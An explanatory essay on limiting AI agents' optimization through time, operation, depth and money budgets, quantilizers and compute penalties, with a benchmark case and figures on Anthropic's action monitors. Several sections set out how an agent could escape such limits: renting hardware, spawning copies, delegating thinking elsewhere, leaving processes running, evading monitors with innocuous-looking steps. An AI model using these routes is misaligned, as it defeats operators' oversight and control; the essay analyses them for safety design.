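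One side of the dispute wants forecasters to model research as a graph of discoveries that depend on each other. People who picture a deep, narrow graph expect extra labor to achieve almost nothing, while people who picture a wide one, with ways around most obstacles, expect large gains. The other side doubts that forecasters will learn much from invented graphs, and would rather study how AI companies divide their research now and what economists have measured. But there is also little evidence for any particular exponent. A defender of the formula described 0.4 as about the harshest discount he had heard of, and recalled only that it came from studies of software engineering.

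Such studies concern human teams, which lose time training newcomers and passing on what colleagues already know. Identical copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge, so they might lose less time this way. But they are also more likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would make each additional copy less useful.

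## What a time limit leaves unrestrained

A time limit is the easiest effort budget to enforce, since the operator needs only a clock and a way to stop the agent. How much it restrains the agent depends on the hardware. If P processors each perform at most v operations per second, then after t seconds

work ≤ P · v · t

serial depth ≤ v · t

A time limit bounds total computation only if the agent can't get more processors or faster ones, and it bounds serial depth only if the agent can't get faster ones.

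Suppose an agent has an hour to choose a plan, and evaluating one plan takes a minute. With one processor it can evaluate 60 plans, and the best of them scores about 5.9 bits. With 10,000 processors it can evaluate 600,000 plans, and the best scores about 19.2 bits. The serial depth is practically the same in both cases. It consists of one evaluation followed by rounds of pairwise comparison to find the best plan, with 6 rounds for 60 plans and 20 for 600,000.

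An agent that keeps revising one plan can make 60 revisions in the hour on either machine. With processors twenty times as fast, it could make 1,200. That is roughly the difference in speed between the two solvers of Rivest's time-lock puzzle.

### Time, steps, operations and money

An operator can also limit consecutive steps, total operations or spending:

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it leaves free | How to measure it |
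|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long the agent runs | The number and speed of processors, and the number of copies | A clock outside the agent's control |
| Consecutive steps | Serial depth, in whatever unit counts as a step | How many steps run side by side, and how much each one computes | A log of which earlier results each step used |
| Total operations | Work, and therefore serial depth too | How the agent arranges the operations, and computation done earlier or elsewhere | Counters on the machines that run the agent |
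| Money | What the agent can buy at current prices | Anything free or already paid for | Bills, or token counts multiplied by a price |

Counting consecutive steps takes the most record-keeping. If two subagents exchange results through a shared file, they will look independent in a log that records only which agent launched which. The cautious rule is to assume that each step depends on everything the agent could have read by then, which never understates the depth but can greatly overstate it.

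A spending limit caps the amount of computation only if the price of computation is known. If that price halves, the same budget buys twice as many operations.

"Hours" can mean either the total time worked by all agents or the time elapsed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project in which nine agents working in parallel spent 800 hours between them. If they shared the time equally, less than four days elapsed.

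### A deadline inside the goal

An operator might write the deadline into the agent's goal instead of stopping the agent from outside, but this doesn't limit the agent's effort before the deadline. Arbital's example is the enchanted broom from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which has to fill a cauldron by 1 p.m. The broom gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full and 0 otherwise. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its cameras or its memory could be faulty. Another bucket of water always makes success very slightly more likely, so a broom that maximizes expected utility will keep pouring until the deadline. If it can make more brooms, they will pour more water by the same deadline.

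The broom's effort can stay limited if its rule is to carry out any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. But the rule permits modest plans without requiring them. Flooding the whole workshop would also fill the cauldron, and the rule doesn't restrict what the broom does after 1 p.m.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that an agent with such a rule may be willing to replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would also reach 95 percent. The entry describes the quantilizer, a design by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, as some progress. Roughly, a quantilizer takes the outcomes that would be likely without its intervention, ranks them by how good it expects them to be, and picks at random from the top 1 percent, say. This makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely as before, the same limit that applies to choosing among 100 random draws.

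A quantilizer thus directly limits the bits of optimization (here to log₂ 100, or about 6.6), not the effort used to reach them. According to Arbital, the design's main advantage is that a quantilizer is not indifferent between remaining a quantilizer and becoming or building a maximizer. However, if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely without intervention, a quantilizer would probably fail to achieve them.

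### The ticket game

An agent has a reason of its own to stop thinking if its utility function subtracts something for each unit of computation. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes this for agents whose thinking is part of the world they act on, such as a program running on a physical chip. The utility function of an embedded agent can therefore refer to that thinking. Developers already do something similar in training. In a method by Alex Graves, a recurrent network decides after each step whether to continue computing, and the training penalizes longer computation.

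The post illustrates the idea with a slot machine that sells tickets. Each ticket shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as she likes at a price of c each and then cashes in the best one for the amount shown. If her best ticket so far shows x, another ticket raises her payoff by an average of

∫ₓ¹ (u − x) du = (1 − x)² / 2

She should buy it only if this is more than c, so she should stop as soon as her best ticket reaches

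1 − √(2c)

At a price of 0.02, the threshold is 0.80. One ticket in five exceeds it, so on average she buys five, pays 0.10 and ends up with a ticket worth 0.90. She would keep buying forever if tickets were free, and she wouldn't buy any at a price above 0.50.

Plans can take the place of tickets, with c as the utility lost in finding and evaluating a plan. The agent still maximizes expected utility, but because searching lowers its utility, it takes the first plan that is good enough. The author suggests that such an agent might not want to change this about itself, since settling for a good enough plan already maximizes its expected utility.

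Unlike a cap, a price restrains the player less as the stakes rise. If every ticket pays 100 times as much and the price stays the same, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and the player buys 50 tickets on average instead of five. A cap of five tickets would still limit the player to five. An operator who relies on a price therefore has to know how much the agent expects to gain.

### A hundred tickets at a time

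Now suppose the machine charges for time instead of tickets, and the player has 100 machines. Each unit of time costs 0.02, as one ticket did before, but yields 100 tickets at once. The best of 100 tickets is below t with probability t¹⁰⁰, so another unit of time is worth

∫ₓ¹ (1 − t¹⁰⁰) dt = (1 − x) − (1 − x¹⁰¹)/101

This equals 0.02 when x is about 0.97:

| | One ticket per unit of time | 100 tickets per unit of time |
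|---|---|---|
| Stops at | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Average number of tickets | 5 | 105 |
| Average total price paid | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| Average value of best ticket | 0.90 | 0.992 |

With 100 machines, the player searches about 21 times as hard and pays about a fifth as much.

No price on time makes the player settle for a ticket worth about 0.90, as she did with one machine. The best of 100 tickets is worth 0.99 on average, so she will buy one unit of time at any price below 0.99 and won't play at all above it. Raising the price from 0.02 to 0.50 lowers the average value of her final ticket only from 0.992 to 0.990.

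A price on each ticket restrains the player in a way that a time limit does not. At 0.02 per ticket, a batch of 100 costs 2.00, more than any ticket can pay. The player goes back to buying one at a time and stops once she has a ticket that pays at least 0.80, however many machines she has.

### Whether the price protects itself

Any real penalty on thinking will have loopholes. The author argues that even a poor penalty would make an agent less likely to find them, because an agent penalized for thinking will tend to accept the first plan that is good enough rather than keep searching. The author's example is an agent that could delegate its thinking to somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. Before it delegates, its thinking is still penalized. If the penalty is large and plenty of good enough plans don't involve delegation, the agent may well choose one of those.

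The ticket game gives a rough estimate of how well the penalty protects against plans that delegate to escape it. If one plan in 10,000 is of this kind, an agent that examines five plans finds one at most 0.05 percent of the time. Parallel hardware that examines 100 plans per unit of time weakens the penalty, so the agent examines 105 plans on average and the chance rises to about 1 percent.

The calculation assumes that the agent finds plans at random. A capable agent doesn't plan that way, and getting help is one of the first things anyone with a large job and little time thinks of. The protection against such an agent may be close to zero.

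The protection also has to hold at every step. The author points out that an agent that escapes the penalty once goes back to full maximization. With a constant 1 percent chance of escape per step, the agent would have a 63 percent chance of escaping within 100 steps. To keep the total chance below 1 percent over 1,000 steps, the chance per step would have to be about one in 100,000. A partial escape reduces the penalty for further thinking, which makes the next escape more likely. The author warns that a small change in the penalty, or in the rewards the agent expects, could therefore cause a sudden change in behavior.

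Another doubt is that, in practice, the penalty would probably apply to all the agent's computation, including what it needs to carry out a plan. It would then favor simple plans as well as short searches, and an operator couldn't adjust one effect without the other. A high enough penalty may also make the agent give up on a hard task, or even switch itself off, because the benefit of any computation wouldn't outweigh the penalty. This might be a welcome safety feature, but it would make the agent less useful. The author does not expect a straightforward version to produce stable mild optimization in real agents and recommends the idea only as a direction for research.

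### Rented hardware, copies and delegated work

An agent under a time limit can get more done by renting more processors. If the limit applies to each program separately, the agent can also start copies of itself, each with the full time allowance. If the limit counts only the time the agent spends computing, the agent can give the problem to another system and wait for the answer without using up its own time. Processes the agent has started may also continue after it stops.

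Limiting the number of operations closes some of these gaps, provided the limit covers the whole task, so that every copy and subagent draws on the same total. An agent allowed 60 evaluations can give ten copies six each and finish sooner, but together they still make only 60 evaluations. Renting hardware would also let the agent finish sooner without giving it more evaluations.

The count covers only machines whose computation the operator can measure. If the agent buys an answer from an outside service, the operator sees the fee but not the computation behind the answer, which may also draw on years of earlier work. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes the difficulty of designing a penalty that covers the thinking an agent delegates, as it should, but not all the thinking that people will do in the future. A reader of the post suggested penalizing the use of negentropy,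 the physical order that computation uses up, because that would make the system "genuinely bounded". The operator would still have to find out which of the world's computers were working for the agent.

The Arbital entry proposes counting the optimizing power of anything an agent creates against the agent, because a limit on the agent's own effort can miss it. A sufficiently intelligent person may at some point find it easier to build an AI system for a job than to do the job herself, and building it takes only bounded effort. Under this proposal, building another mild optimizer could count as mild, but building one that optimizes hard should not. A shared budget of operations partly achieves this, because whatever the second system computes comes out of the same total. The budget fails if that system runs on machines whose operations aren't counted, or keeps running after the counting stops.

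It is also unclear which creations should count. Arbital notes that even a thermostat pushes part of its surroundings toward a target, so an agent could add a lot of optimization to the world without building a complete second agent.

A small computation budget does not stop an agent from optimizing as hard as it can within that budget. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment, so such an agent makes the best use of the computation it has. Arbital's *Limited AGI* proposes that, beyond a limit on the total, the system should want or try to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization. Russell and Subramanian's definition also assumes a fixed machine, and that assumption fails once an agent can rent a bigger one.

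### Budgets in use

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) limits both money and time. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that were still open in August 2026. An AI agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Each attempt ends when the agent has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours, whichever comes first. The agent may delegate to subagents and can use a tool to check how much of its budget is left.

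The budget, rather than the time limit, constrained GPT-6 Astra, the only model that settled any of the conjectures. It settled one for $218 in 15 hours and another for $247 in 16 hours, and its other 66 attempts ran out of money. At about $15 an hour, running for the full 72 hours would have cost around $1,080, so the time limit alone would have let the agent spend over three times as much as the budget did.

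The run also shows how a money limit can go wrong. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the program used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterward and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. They couldn't correct for Astra having paced its spending by the wrong figure. When it had actually spent $300, its tool showed about $140 still available.

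How much searching an agent can do on a given budget also depends on what else it must spend the budget on. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of a budget can therefore go into writing a solution in the required form. This is another case of the problem of separating deciding from carrying out, and the same $300 would probably allow a much wider search if the agent could answer in plain English.

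Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved one of the conjectures in all six attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. A cap of $100 would have stopped four of them. But if one attempt in three succeeds for less than $100, an agent that can start over twice, with a new $100 cap each time, has a 70 percent chance of success. Six attempts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why a cap has to cover the whole task rather than each attempt.

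Across all these attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. A budget also doesn't limit people working outside it, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them through a collection of proofs that OpenAI published that month.

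A time limit restrains even less when many agents work at once. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. In one hour, that many agents do about 30,000 hours of work, or nearly three and a half years. The number of agents alone doesn't measure how strongly they optimize anything, since they may be working on thousands of unrelated jobs. Total computation would be a better guide to the scale of the effort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that would help the public follow developers' progress, one of which is how they allocate computing power.

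### Limiting work and depth together

A cap on total work also caps serial depth, but a separate, lower cap on depth is useful when a job needs many operations and only a short chain of them. Suppose an agent has to review 10,000 documents at one minute each, then merge its findings in pairs at one minute per merge. The work is about 20,000 minutes, but the serial depth is only 15 minutes. A cap of 20,000 minutes on work alone would also allow the agent to spend two weeks revising a single plan 20,000 times. Adding a 20-minute cap on depth would prevent that while still allowing the review.

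Adding a cap on serial depth to a cap on total computation can greatly lower the ceiling on optimization. If each evaluation takes one minute and the search learns only which candidate won each round, the ceiling falls from more than 10,000 bits to about 200. The cap on total computation is still needed to limit parallel search.

Together, the two caps also limit the running time on any known machine. Under a greedy schedule, a job within both caps takes at most 20,000/P + 20 minutes on P processors, or 40 minutes on a thousand. But an operator who knows only the running time can't work out either the work or the depth. Measuring both takes little more effort than measuring depth alone, because both can be calculated from the log of which step used which results. The serial depth is the longest path through the log, and the work is the sum over all steps.

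The main argument against a joint limit is that the operator has to know in advance how much total computation and serial depth a job needs. Many jobs turn out to need more revisions than expected. A strict cap on depth will cut these jobs short, but a cap loose enough to let them finish also allows the long searches it was meant to stop. An agent that is short of steps may also skip the wrong ones, such as a final check that would have caught a mistake. And a cap on steps gets weaker as models learn to do more in each forward pass, so the operator would have to keep revising it.

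These objections are weak for jobs that an operator runs repeatedly, such as the document review, because earlier runs show how much work and depth the job takes. They are much stronger for open-ended research, where nobody knows beforehand how much of either a job will need.

### Harm that takes little computation

A more basic objection to every effort budget is that some harmful actions take little effort to find. An agent can delete a company's only backup with a single command, and choosing that command takes hardly any search. A trained model may also propose a harmful plan as its first idea, because the computation behind the idea took place during training.

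As with best-of-N sampling, a cap on evaluations protects only against plans that are rare among those the agent would consider. If one plan in 100 is harmful and the scorer rates harmful plans above all others, an agent that evaluates only 60 plans still has a 45 percent chance of picking a harmful one.

Arbital accepts this objection. An agent told to paint one car pink might find a plan that takes little effort and still fills galaxies with pink cars. The entry therefore treats mild optimization as one of several safeguards, to be combined with a small, clearly achievable goal and a penalty for side effects. Mildness can also reduce a weakness in each of the other two. For example, an agent that minimizes its side effects as hard as it can will tend to exploit any flaw in how its designers measure them, while a mildly optimizing agent might never find the flaw.

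Checking each action before it happens protects more directly against a single destructive command. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a monitor at Anthropic screens everything the agents on its most-used internal platform do, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. Such a monitor may also have trouble with a plan whose steps each look harmless. If finding that plan requires a long search, a budget can keep the agent from finding it.
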